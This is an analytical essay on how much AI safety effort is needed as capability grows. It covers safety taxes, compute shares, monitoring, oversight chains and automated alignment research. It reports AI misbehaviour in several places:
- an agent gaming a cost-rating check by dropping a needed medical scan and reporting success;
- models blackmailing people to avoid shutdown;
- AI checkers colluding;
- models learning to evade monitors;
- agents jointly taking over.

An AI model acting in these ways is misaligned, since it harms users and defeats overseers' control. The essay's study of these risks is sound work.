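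Some historical data fit logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. But Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grew with the logarithm of all contributors only in mature fields, and with the square root in young ones. AI safety is a young field. Under square-root returns, quadrupling the effort would halve the value of another researcher-year, whereas under logarithmic returns it would cut that value to a quarter.

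The bigger weakness in the reply is that it adds up the benefits of separate solutions, when preventing a catastrophe may require all of them. Suppose alignment consists of two independent problems, each with a difficulty between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and researchers split 10,000 researcher-years equally between the two. They then have a 3% chance of having solved both, and another 100 researcher-years adds 0.04 percentage points, about a third of the gain with a single problem. If both problems were ten times easier, the gain would be 0.09 points. So the optimist and the pessimist no longer agree on how much another researcher helps, because solving one problem helps only if the other is solved too.

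### The edges of the range

The other common complaint is that the answer comes from the bounds, L and U, which somebody made up. *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, is about the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of expressing ignorance that gives a log-uniform prior for an unknown scale. Gelman thinks that no prior is objective, that a prior is a model of the world like any other, and that conclusions can be sensitive to it.

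The upper edge, U, matters less because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. If researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work without solving the problem, the next 100 add 0.43 percentage points to the chance of solving it when U is 100,000 and 0.09 when U is 1 billion. The calculation should still include uncertainty about U, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends for any uncertain factor. Someone who thinks those two values of U equally likely should average the gains, which gives 0.26 points. Using only the geometric mean of the two values, 10 million, gives 0.14.

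The lower edge can matter much more. Another commenter on Kwa's post argued that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would achieve nothing, since distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. Cotton-Barratt allows for such cases, in which a problem has an unpredictable part and a routine part of known size, so the total cannot plausibly be smaller than the routine part.

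Part of alignment may also be routine work, such as testing a method on large models and installing it at every developer. If this work takes 15,000 researcher-years, the field would not reach that total until about 2033 at its recent growth rate. If AI becomes dangerous before then, adding a few researchers would make no difference, and only much faster growth of the field would help.

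## Requirements proportional to capability

Testing a safety method and installing it everywhere takes a fixed amount of effort only if developers do it once. If they have to test every new system and monitor it in use, the total effort keeps growing. The simplest assumption is that required safety effort grows in proportion to capability, so b = 1 and R(C) = aC.

The effort ratio is then (S/C)/a, so risk depends only on the safety tax, S/C. A field with 5,000 researcher-years of safety work and 100,000 of capability work has a tax of 5%. Doubling both amounts leaves the tax, and therefore the risk, unchanged.

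It does change what another researcher-year is worth. If g is the success function, so that p = g(S/C), differentiating with respect to S gives

marginal value = g′(S/C) / C

The numerator is the same in both fields and C is twice as large in the second, so one more researcher-year there raises the chance of success by half as much. With the logistic function, k = 1 and even odds at a 5% tax, the increase is 50 in a million in the smaller field and 25 in a million in the larger one. Doubling S also halved the marginal value under the fixed requirement with a log-uniform range, but in that case it raised the chance of success, while here it only keeps the chance from falling.

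The derivative of g(S/C) with respect to C is −g′(S/C) × S/C². Withholding a unit of capability effort therefore does S/C times as much good as adding a unit of safety effort, and a 1% cut in C does as much good as a 1% rise in S. At a 5% tax (S/C = 0.05), one researcher-year of safety work does as much good as preventing 20 researcher-years of capability work. When someone moves from capability research to safety research, about 95% of the benefit comes from the added safety work and 5% from the reduction in capability work.

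### Rules about shares

Anyone who proposes a permanent percentage for safety is assuming something close to this model, since with any other exponent the required percentage would change as AI improved.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that the US government set minimum shares of compute. Its example reserves 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish, leaving 5% for capability research. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, raise it if the research proved useful, and keep adjusting it as auditors measured capabilities.

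OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made the best-known pledge, to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to solving the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. Some readers took this to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have over the period, which would fit the proportional model. Read literally, the pledge is a fixed amount for a problem with an end date, as the previous section assumes. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fifth of the 2023 total is 4% of the total a year later and 0.8% the year after that.

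About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated even the promised compute.

### What laboratories spend now

The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Press accounts differ on what the figures cover. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as the share for safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety work.

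The data cover one week at one company, and Gan notes that they rest on best-effort labels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative. Anthropic also says that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute.

The 6% is also a share of research compute, while the AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, internal use and free users. If research alone took about 73%, safety got about 4% of all compute, a little below the AI Futures Project's starting minimum.

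Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of each company's publications as safety, capability or something else. This method captures work that needs little compute, but it gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. The figure for Google DeepMind comes from an index of papers, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from website posts, so the paper warns against comparing them directly.

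Comparing these shares with the tax requires dividing safety effort by capability effort alone. The table assumes that all research compute or money not spent on safety goes to capability, and that this split lasts long enough for the running totals to match it.

| Division of resources | S/C | Capability effort offset by one unit of safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of research compute for safety | 0.064 | 16 |
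| One third of the research budget for safety | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25% of all compute for safety, 5% for capability | 5 | 0.2 |

In the last row, withholding a unit of capability effort does five times as much good as adding a unit of safety effort.

The ratio of cumulative safety effort to cumulative capability effort, S/C, takes time to adjust when the rules change. Suppose safety effort has always been 5% of capability effort and a new rule raises it to 25%. If cumulative capability effort grows 35% a year, roughly the growth in capability headcount, S/C will be about 10% after a year, because most of the cumulative effort dates from before the rule. If cumulative capability effort doubles every six months, S/C will be 20% after a year.

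### Why the requirement might be proportional

Monitoring is the clearest example of a proportional requirement. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitoring system checks every action before it takes effect. The system examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. With twice as many agents, it would have twice as many decisions to check. If each check uses a constant fraction of the resources used by the action it covers, the resources needed for monitoring grow in proportion to use.

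Human review doesn't work this way. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. If the number of flags doubled and reviewers still read 50, the cost of review would stay the same, but a smaller fraction of the worrying cases would reach a person.

Testing and repair also recur, because each new system can fail in ways the last one didn't. OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave the example of training models on people's judgments of their answers, a method then in use that would stop working because people can't reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than they are. This shows that methods can stop working as capability grows, but not that replacing them takes twice the work when capability doubles, which no one seems to have measured.

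### What a share leaves out

Part of the required safety effort is fixed. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 researcher-years for methods that every system can use, plus 5% of capability effort, C, for testing and monitoring. The required tax is then 15% when C is 100,000 researcher-years and 6% when C is a million. A single percentage for every company would be too low for a small developer that has to work out the methods itself, and too high for a large one.

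Share rules also don't account for how much the work achieves. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers while AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a probability taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Safety research builds knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous, and the rate of learning depends on safety's share of compute. The laboratory's compute grows eightfold over the period, so a constant 5% share provides eight times as much safety compute by the end, but learning is no faster. If learning depends on the amount of compute instead, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 59%.

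Gan also tests a fixed allocation of compute, with 50% for capability and 14.5% for safety, under different assumptions about safety research. If the research is 1.5 times as productive as in the main case, the chance of catastrophe is 31%. If it is much less productive, carries over only partly to stronger systems and speeds up capability, the chance is 98%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured this productivity. Regulators who fix compute shares know when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be, whereas a cap on risk would set the level of danger but leave the length of the delay uncertain.

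A constant share may also put the effort at the wrong time. In Gan's main case, a constant 14.8% share of compute for safety, taken entirely from customers, leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory that starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and cuts the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability lowers the chance to 51%, with the same loss to customers. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects at every later stage, and customers lose little while the models are still weak.

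The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, because it thinks a constant share slows progress mostly at low levels of capability, when the danger is smaller and AI systems can't yet help much with alignment. The two analyses differ mainly over how fast safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan's main case assumes no increase in productivity, but Gan accepts that a fast enough increase would reverse the order.

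The ratio model and Gan's more detailed model do agree that, with 14.8% of compute in safety and 50% in capability, moving a unit of compute to safety does more good if it comes from capability than from customers. The advantage is 30% in the ratio model, because S/C is 30% and taking compute from capability also lowers C. In Gan's model it is 25%. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive, Gan's model gives the opposite result. The unit from capability then does 8 to 19% less good than the one from customers, because slower development means more months of exposure to each dangerous system. The ratio model can't show this effect because it doesn't include time.

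### Work that counts as both

Any rule that reserves a share of compute for safety research needs someone to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because the company knows far more about the work. It proposes making companies publish whatever they do with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But the company might keep its best code out of experiments that it has to publish, which would make the safety results less relevant to its real systems.

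Spillover from safety work to capability matters much more when safety's share of compute is high than at today's shares. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability directly. The effective share for capability then rises from 5% to 10%, and S/C falls from 5 to 2.5. At Anthropic's 6% of research compute for safety, the same rate of spillover would lower S/C by about 1%.

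### Taxing only the dangerous tasks

A company could reserve expensive safety measures for the few AI tasks where a failure could be catastrophic, such as developing and deploying frontier models. For these it could use slower, more heavily vetted agents, perhaps at a hundred times the usual cost. A common objection is that a company that pays for such measures will lose customers to one that doesn't, but this assumes that the company uses them for everything its AI does.

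If a fraction q of tasks gets treatment that multiplies their cost by m, the total cost rises by a fraction q(m − 1). A hundredfold cost adds 9.9% to the total if it applies to one task in a thousand, and 9,900% if it applies to every task. If only a few tasks needed such treatment, price would no longer rule out safe but very expensive systems, so research on them would be worth more than it looks.

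The saving depends on q being small. If one task in a hundred is critical, the same treatment doubles the total cost. Developers would also have to know which tasks are critical and stop ordinary agents from reaching critical systems by another route, much as companies let only a few employees use the bank account. However much developers spent, the risk from untreated tasks would remain. If those tasks carried a tenth of the original risk, total risk could never fall below that tenth.

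Concentration would lower a, the required tax, but the requirement would stay proportional to capability only if the critical fraction stayed constant as AI improved. That fraction may be rising. Business Today reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the critical fraction rose from 0.1% to 1% while capability grew tenfold, spending on the expensive treatment would have to grow a hundredfold, so b would be 2.

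## Requirements that grow faster than capability

When the requirement exponent b is above 1, the required tax, aC^(b−1), rises with capability. If b is 1.5 and a 5% tax is enough today, each tenfold rise in capability effort multiplies the required tax by the square root of ten, about 3.2, so the first tenfold rise takes it to about 16%.

| Capability effort, C (researcher-years) | Required safety effort | Required tax | Safety's share of all effort |
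|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 million | 158,000 | 16% | 14% |
| 10 million | 5 million | 50% | 33% |
| 100 million | 158 million | 158% | 61% |

These are running totals. The tax on current spending has to be higher, because each extra unit of capability effort requires b times the average tax. When the required tax is 16%, the next dollar of capability work requires 24 cents of safety work, and when it is 158%, the next dollar requires $2.37.

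How fast the required tax rises depends heavily on how far b is above 1. Starting from 5%, the tax reaches 100% after capability effort has grown 20-fold if b is 2, 400-fold if b is 1.5, and 3.2 million-fold if b is 1.2. If capability effort grows fivefold a year, like training compute, those increases take about two, four and nine years. For the next few years, an exponent of 1.2 would be hard to tell from a proportional requirement.

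Capability can still grow safely under a rising tax. Once safety takes most of the resources, capability effort can grow at 1/b times the rate of total resources. With b = 1.5, a tenfold rise in total resources then allows about 4.6 times as much capability effort. Withholding capability work also helps more than it does under a proportional requirement. At a 5% tax, adding one researcher-year of safety work helps as much as withholding 13 researcher-years of capability work when b is 1.5, or 20 when b is 1.

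*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applies the same power law separately to each kind of risk, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If developers find and correct failures one by one, the exponent b for a risk is the sum of two exponents, one for the number of failures and one for the effort needed to correct each failure. For example, if the number of failures grows as C^0.7 and the effort per correction as C^0.5, b is 1.2. Many arguments for a steep curve show only that failures will become more numerous or harder to correct, which is compatible with any b above 0.

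### Higher stakes and more actions

More capable systems can do more damage, and the larger a disaster is, the less willing people are to risk it. Risk analysts express this with an F-N curve, which caps the frequency F of accidents that kill N people. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies this to AI by requiring F × N^α to stay below a constant, with α at least 1. If α is 1, a system that could kill ten times as many people is allowed to cause disasters at most a tenth as often.

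More capable systems also do more, and each action is another chance to fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives a formula for how long people keep control of AI if developers repeat a risky step at regular intervals. If each step has a 1% chance of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control halves every 69 steps. That takes almost six years at one step a month, but only about seven months at ten steps a month. To keep the halving time at almost six years with ten steps a month, developers would have to cut the failure rate to 0.1% per step.

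Suppose that both the potential damage and the number of actions grow in proportion to capability. The tolerable failure rate per action then falls as 1/C², so a tenfold rise in capability calls for a hundredfold fall in the failure rate. Yao proves only that the tolerable error shrinks towards zero as capability grows. The exponent depends on how much work it takes to reduce the failure rate:

| Effect of doubling safety effort on the failure rate | Exponent b |
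|---|---|
| Cuts it by 5% | 27 |
| Halves it | 2 |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 1 |
| Cuts it to an eighth | 0.67 |

The first row uses Hazem's assumption about the effect of doubling safety research. With an exponent of 27, even a 10% rise in capability would require 13 times the safety effort. At the other extreme, if every tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same amount of additional effort, the required effort grows only with the logarithm of capability. Higher stakes and more actions therefore increase the required effort, but it grows faster than capability only if doubling the effort leaves more than a quarter of the failures in place.

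One reply is that a single fix can prevent many failures. If a model deceives users because of one bad batch of training data, replacing that batch fixes the problem in every conversation, however many there are. The number of actions then drops out of the calculation, the tolerable failure rate falls as 1/C, and every exponent in the table halves. The damage also has a ceiling, because once AI could cause human extinction, more capability would not raise the number of possible deaths.

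### Work that overseers cannot judge

The case for a proportional requirement rests on the assumption that checking an action takes a constant fraction of the resources the action uses. But each check may take more resources as the work gets harder to understand. If the number of actions grows in proportion to capability and the resources needed per check grow as C^0.5, the total grows as C^1.5. Any steady power-law rise in the resources needed per check would put b above 1, so this argument supports a requirement that grows faster than capability if checks do become more demanding in this way.

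The premise, which OpenAI's 2023 announcement shared, is that people can't reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that when a person can see from a transcript that the model misbehaved, developers know what to correct and can try again. If the system is smarter than its overseers, its mistakes may be too subtle for them to notice. The MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that this problem is unavoidable for the most valuable work, because if people can work out all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

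The same problem affects safety research, since someone has to decide which proposed methods work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an organisation that can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds the premise into an economic model where more computing power widens the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can verify. In its illustrative paths, alignment eventually declines steadily when human oversight is fixed at a low level (0.1), but stays higher when oversight is fixed at a high level (0.5), even as the same gap widens. If a high enough fixed level of oversight keeps working, the required safety effort may be closer to proportional to capability than the widening gap suggests. But in the model, oversight also makes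 later oversight harder, because the work of verifying agents produces training data that helps them improve.

Hubinger doesn't think developers have run into this problem yet. Reviewers sometimes use a model to help with long transcripts, but only because there is so much to read. They could still understand the transcripts without help.

The main reply is that AI can check AI. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. Whether checking then takes more effort depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Engels and colleagues model oversight as a contest in which each side's skill depends on its general capability. If both sides gain skill at the same rate and the capability gap stays constant, oversight never gets harder. In three of the four games they tested, overseers gained more from extra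 capability than their opponents did, though the chance of successful oversight generally fell as the gap widened.

Developers could oversee a much stronger model through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. But every link has to work. If each of ten links independently has a 95% chance of working, the whole chain has about a 60% chance.

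That calculation assumes the links fail independently. A commenter on Jan Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so one may miss another's errors. Yudkowsky worries that the checker may cooperate with the system it is checking, because two sufficiently intelligent AIs with different goals could agree to let a dangerous design through and split the gains. If so, AI checkers would work for systems around human level and fail for much stronger ones.

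Developers might look inside the model instead of judging its work. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason for this to get harder with scale, because greater capability can make a model better at pretending to be aligned without clearly making it better at not thinking about the pretense. Yudkowsky replies that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to evade the detector, as in the studies of written reasoning that Großmann cites. Both could be right if developers used such detectors only for monitoring, not training.

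### Interactions among many agents

If the number of agents grows in proportion to capability and every pair needs checking, the required effort grows as the square of capability (C²), because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's most-used platform would form about 450 million pairs, and twice as many would form 1.8 billion.

But most pairs of agents never interact. If each agent works with ten others, 30,000 agents form only 150,000 working pairs, and doubling the number of agents only doubles that number. A monitor that reads agents' messages would also have nothing to process for pairs that never communicate. So adding agents makes the requirement grow faster than capability only if each agent also works with more and more others.

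A group of agents can be dangerous even if each pair looks harmless. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith considers a world where only other powerful agents can restrain a powerful agent. No single agent could take over, but all of them together could. Developers might prevent this by blocking or monitoring every channel the agents could use to communicate, and the effort required depends on the number of channels. Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents whose interactions people can't follow.

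Agents might also act together without communicating. Carlsmith's examples include a war that makes people vulnerable, giving many agents a reason to seize power at the same time, and an attempt by one agent that prompts others to join in. Alignment training could cover all copies of a model at once, but the copies would also share any flaw that training missed, making them more likely to act at the same time. If training does cover every copy, adding agents increases the harm from a failure much more than the effort needed for training.

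### Unintended ways to meet an objective

Measurable objectives usually have loopholes. In one test from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an agent had to recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, and its plan had to earn a green rating for cost. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model read the program that assigned the rating and found that the limit was $500. It chose $450 of laboratory tests, left out the abdominal scan and reported success.

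A more capable system searches more widely, so it should find more loopholes. This is a reason to expect the required safety effort to grow with capability, but it doesn't show how fast. If the difficulty of finding loopholes ranges over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in search should find about as many new ones as the last, as Cotton-Barratt argued for research problems. The number of fixes would then grow with the logarithm of capability. The required effort would grow faster than capability only if the effort per fix grew at least in proportion to capability.

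The usual reply is that more capable models also better understand what people want. In the benchmark, the larger Qwen model refused such shortcuts more often than the smaller one, but the larger of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models took them more often than the smaller one.

Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, argues more broadly that simple methods are very effective. Anthropic audits its models by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. Anthropic also added some training examples and prompts to reduce agentic misalignment, in which models do things like blackmail people to avoid being shut down. The rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there. If a small set of fixes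 keeps working as models improve, the curve of required safety effort against capability is closer to flat than steep.

Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models write. Hubinger agrees, and points out that the misaligned models so far wrote out their bad reasoning and hid it badly. Hubinger is still most concerned about training on long tasks such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps with almost any goal. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25% chance that such training would be catastrophic. Developers have done little of it so far.

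A system can also understand what people want without wanting it. Yudkowsky argues that a system's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that looks right in training and goes wrong elsewhere. Abilities would then carry over to new situations better than good goals do, and developers would have to correct the goals themselves. This could make the required safety effort grow faster than capability, but only if the number of corrections or the effort each one takes also grew faster than capability.

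### Losing the chance to try again

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that developers of a system that could kill everyone have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can test weaker systems, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones. For example, a system has little reason to deceive its developers until it is capable enough for deception to work. If deception appears at a typical point among the problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems would appear later than it does.

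This argument shows that the requirement is higher, but not that it grows faster than capability. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple ideas that work. On this view, the requirement is fixed but very hard to meet without retries. If retries are lost once, when AI first becomes able to take over, the loss adds a jump to the curve.

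Irreversible mistakes could still make the curve steeper if more capable systems have more parts that developers must get right. Suppose a safety method depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all of them hold is about 36%. With 40, each would need a 97.5% chance of holding to keep the overall chance about the same. If halving an assumption's chance of failure takes twice the effort, 40 assumptions need four times the total effort of 20. With retries, developers could replace each assumption that failed, and 40 would need only about twice the effort. If the number of assumptions grows as C^0.75, then b is 0.75 with retries and 1.5 without them.

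Carlsmith replies that a first critical try may be avoidable. If people and their defences stay strong enough relative to every AI system, no single system will ever be able to take over, and developers could learn from any failed attempt. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards, but that it is harder to ensure that many superintelligent agents could not take over together. Engineers also sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, because they have learned enough from similar work at lower stakes.

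The disagreement, then, is about how much developers can learn from safer systems. Hubinger wants more work on model organisms, which Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes as toy environments for studying misalignment in real models. Researchers create the misalignment themselves, so they can tell whether a remedy worked. For future systems, Hubinger expects such tests to provide the best evidence that a training method is safe.

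Yudkowsky doubts that results from toy systems would carry over, because a system that really could defeat its creators must choose whether to do so, and no toy system has that choice. A fix developed on a toy system may fail once the system is much more intelligent. If the results do carry over well, developers can still use trial and error, and the required safety effort grows more slowly with capability.

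### One steep requirement is enough

The total requirement can become steep even if some of the arguments are wrong. Canale shows that when several risks each have their own exponent, the risk with the largest exponent, among those that developers correct, eventually dominates the total. Suppose the required tax is 5% today, with 4.5 points going to risks whose requirement is proportional to capability and 0.5 points to a risk with b = 1.5. After capability effort grows a hundredfold, the required tax is 9.5%, and more than half of it goes to the second risk. After ten-thousandfold growth, it is 54.5%.

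Someone who measured the total requirement today would find an exponent of about 1.05 and predict a tax of 7.9% after ten-thousandfold growth. Any estimate based on smaller models would be too low for the same reason if several such risks are present, so the exponents below 1 that Canale measured for several risks in small open models don't rule out a steeper curve later. This result doesn't hold if some risks level off or disappear as models grow, in which case measurements on small models could overestimate the requirement.

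Canale also models developers who enlarge a system to restore the capability that corrections use up. With any exponent above 1, steady growth eventually fails, because a larger system needs more corrections in proportion to its size. Each enlargement has to be bigger than the last to keep a fixed share of capability free. In one simulation, where the largest exponent among the corrected risks is 1.65, developers double the system's size twice in the first step and 21 times in the seventh.

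Developers don't correct risks that nobody detects, so these risks don't add to what developers spend. In Canale's simulation, developers correct every failure they find, but the share of all failures that they find falls from 90% to 48% as the system grows about 2,600-fold. The share falls because Canale assumes that the undetected risk grows fastest. If the undetected risk grew more slowly than the fastest-growing detected risk, the share would eventually rise towards 100%.

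## Requirements that peak and then fall

Even if the safety requirement grows faster than capability today, it may not always do so. Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. Weak systems can do little harm, so they need little safety work. Once the technology is mature, nobody has anything important left to learn about making it more powerful or safer, and developers need only safety upkeep, which takes a constant share of resources. In between, they need both upkeep and research into how to make the technology safe.

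Cotton-Barratt presents a peak followed by a fall as the typical case. There could also be several peaks, or no peak above the final level, which is most likely if developers finish the safety research before they finish making the technology efficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety upkeep takes 1% of capability effort. Systems need no other safety work until capability effort passes 100,000 researcher-years, but by 1 million they also need 190,000 researcher-years of one-time research.

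| Capability effort, C (researcher-years) | Required safety effort | Required tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% |
| 10 million | 290,000 | 2.9% |
| 100 million | 1.19 million | 1.2% |

The tax falls after the peak, but the required total keeps rising. The requirement exponent between the first two rows is 2.3. Extrapolating at that exponent would predict a tax of 400% at 10 million, but the true figure is 2.9%.

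*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes a similar rise and fall in the risk itself, called an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Risk falls in this model because a richer society will give up more for safety, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's account safety eventually needs a smaller share.

### The shape of the peak

Cotton-Barratt names four features that determine how hard it is to coordinate on enough safety spending, and guesses that the height of the peak matters most. Coordination should be fairly easy if the required tax never exceeds 0.1%, but it will have to be very serious if safety ever needs a thousand times as much spending as capability.

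The later developers realise that they will fall short at the peak, the more sharply they must raise safety spending to catch up. In the example, a field that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability has done half the required work when the peak arrives. If developers realise this when capability effort is 500,000, they can catch up by spending 30 cents on safety for each further dollar of capability work. If they realise it at 900,000, they need to spend $1.10 on safety per dollar.

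Duration matters because people may accept a temporary burden more readily than a lasting one. The required tax in the example stays above 10% until capability effort reaches 2.1 million. That takes under six months if capability effort grows fivefold a year, and two and a half years if it grows 35% a year. Faster progress makes the peak briefer but more sudden.

The last feature is the level at which the requirement settles after it falls. A high final level would be a problem even after a low peak, because competition has time to reduce any spending that has to continue indefinitely.

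### Why the peak might come just above human ability

In October 2024 Cotton-Barratt placed the peak in required AI safety effort in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Four things would have to be true for this to hold.

Systems below that level would have to take fairly little effort to keep safe. This looks right so far, since people can still read and judge most of what current models write.

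A lot of new research would have to become necessary soon after AI systems become more capable than their overseers. That is plausible if human checking keeps weaker systems safe, though nobody knows how abruptly it fails. Cotton-Barratt also suggests that some safety work may only be possible once AI reaches a certain level. Developers could not do that work in advance, which would make the peak more sudden.

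The burden would then have to fall, either because the research is finished or because much stronger AI does it with few resources. The second case assumes that developers can trust the stronger AI with the research.

Finally, AI would have to speed up capability research before it speeds up safety research. If it sped up both together, there might be no peak. The usual reason to expect capability research to speed up first is that it has better metrics. Researchers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that alignment research needs to measure whether a deployed system does something harmful, and nobody can safely run that test on a system able to cause a catastrophe. Alignment researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and have to judge what the results imply.

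The same paper predicts that this judgment will get harder as agents design more elaborate experiments and misaligned systems have more strategies available. Training agents on human approval also leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A safety assessment could then be convincing but wrong, leading developers to believe they had met the requirement when they hadn't.

Automation can produce a peak in the required safety tax, possibly a large one, even if the safety problem itself never gets harder. Suppose developers need 10 cents of safety work for each dollar of capability work, and AI then makes some tasks ten times cheaper. If those tasks cover all of capability research but only 80% of safety research, the dollar of capability work now costs 10 cents and the safety work it requires costs 2.8 cents, so the tax rises from 10% to 28%. If the tasks become a hundred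 times cheaper, the tax rises to 208%. When AI learns to do the remaining 20% of safety research as cheaply, the tax drops back to 10%.

Capability research probably also has parts that AI can't speed up, such as finding a new kind of model or waiting for computing power. If these make up 5% of it, the required tax in the hundredfold case is 35%, and it can't exceed 40% however fast AI gets. The height of the peak depends mostly on the ratio of the two shares that AI can't speed up, which are 20% and 5% here. Nobody has good estimates of either share.

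### Philosophical competence

Some of the remaining safety research resembles philosophy, such as deciding what a system should aim for and what would count as evidence that it does. Experiments rarely settle such questions, so bad answers can persist for a long time. The objection to a peak and fall is that AI may become superhuman at engineering without becoming competent at philosophy. Required safety effort would then stay at its peak well past moderate superintelligence, and might not fall at all.

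Cotton-Barratt's later essay, *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), partly answers this objection. It separates empirical research (experiments), conceptual research (what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Empirical research needs almost the same abilities as capability research, so AI should take over both at about the same time. But Cotton-Barratt concedes much of the objection by arguing that conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

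But Cotton-Barratt thinks people can help AI get better at conceptual research, for example by curating training data and building benchmarks for conceptual skill. An AI that did this research well would nearly finish the job, since it could work out how to automate the rest. Until then, the other two kinds of work have to keep systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe. On this view, the peak ends when AI can do good conceptual research, which could be some time after it surpasses people at most other things.

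### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. The most direct test so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

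For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five public benchmarks and was zero if any failed to improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

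The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly luck. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

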